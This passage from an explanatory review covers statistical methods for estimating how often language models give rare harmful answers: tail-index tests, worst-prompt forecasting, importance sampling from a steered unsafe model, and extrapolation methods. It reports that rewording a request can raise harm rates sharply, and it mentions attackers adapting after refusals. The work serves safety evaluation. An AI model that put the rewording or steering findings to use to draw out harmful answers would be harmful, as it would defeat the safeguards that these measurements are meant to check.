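The study provides stronger evidence that tail indices are hard to estimate than that they are useless. Only one pair of models had similar enough means and tail averages to test the idea, and their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum. Zhou reports that the procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, even with the planned 1,570 answers above the threshold.

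The final comparison used only answers above the 99th percentile, about 300 per model, which is below the study's own minimum of 500. With that many answers, even an ordinary test would reach 80% power only if the true difference were at least about 0.23. A 500-prompt evaluation has only five answers above the 99th percentile, so its tail index estimate would be almost pure noise.

### From an evaluation to a million requests

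A developer may also want to know how many severe answers a model will give after release. The simplest forecast, used in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), multiplies the observed failure rate by the expected number of requests. Model B's 2% failure rate gives a forecast of 20,000 severe answers per million requests. The calculation assumes that conditions stay fixed and users don't adapt, and it depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Model A's forecast is 100,000 failures per million requests if any harm counts, but zero if only scores above 0.5 count. Even with that stricter definition, several thousand failures per million would be consistent with the data.

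Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating the chance that it produces a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny. They then forecast how high the chance will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the chance *p* for every prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*).
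3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

If 1% of prompts have a *p* above 0.0001 and 0.1% have a *p* above 0.001, −log *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. On the line, each further tenfold step in rarity multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a *p* above 0.006 and one in 100,000 above 0.02.

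In forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings for that task. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer.

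That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but poor for comparing similar models. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy was 79% when the true chances differed more than a hundredfold.

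The method also assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as real requests. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks that assumption. The longest tested forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation, so a forecast for billions of requests extrapolates far beyond the tested range.

### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Step 1 requires many sampled answers when *p* is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and collected 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When the models always picked the most likely word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When answers were sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer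 to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

They reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. The analyst modifies the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each harmful answer by

chance of that answer from the original model / chance of it from the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the model being tested to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of direct sampling, and could estimate chances of failure of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and still relies on the grader.

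The chance of a harmful answer can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of roughly one in a million, but this rose to 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. An evaluation that uses only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst results in the other 70%. But all the rewordings came from 309 requests, so a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups. The test therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for entirely new requests. Holding out all 25 versions of some requests would be a harder and more relevant check.

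In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate whether safety training has made an already rare failure rarer. In their main example, 2,000 answers from each version of a model typically contain no failures, so counting failures can't distinguish the versions. They push the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction from safety training until failures are common, then measure the failure rate and how quickly it is changing. From these measurements, they extrapolate back to the original models along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

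Of 41 estimates of rates as low as about one in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Each estimate took up to about 1,000 graded answers, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The estimates rely on an assumed line, and the rate could change at a different speed closer to the original model. The method also needs the full word probabilities from the model before and after training, which outside evaluators of a closed model don't usually have.

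Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event. This avoids building an unsafe version of the model.

Underestimating the chance of a rare harmful answer can be worse than overestimating it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used very small models to compare methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer the older method.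 But when comparing two models, overestimating the probability for only one of them can reverse the result, so the analyst should use the same method for both and check that its bias is similar for each.
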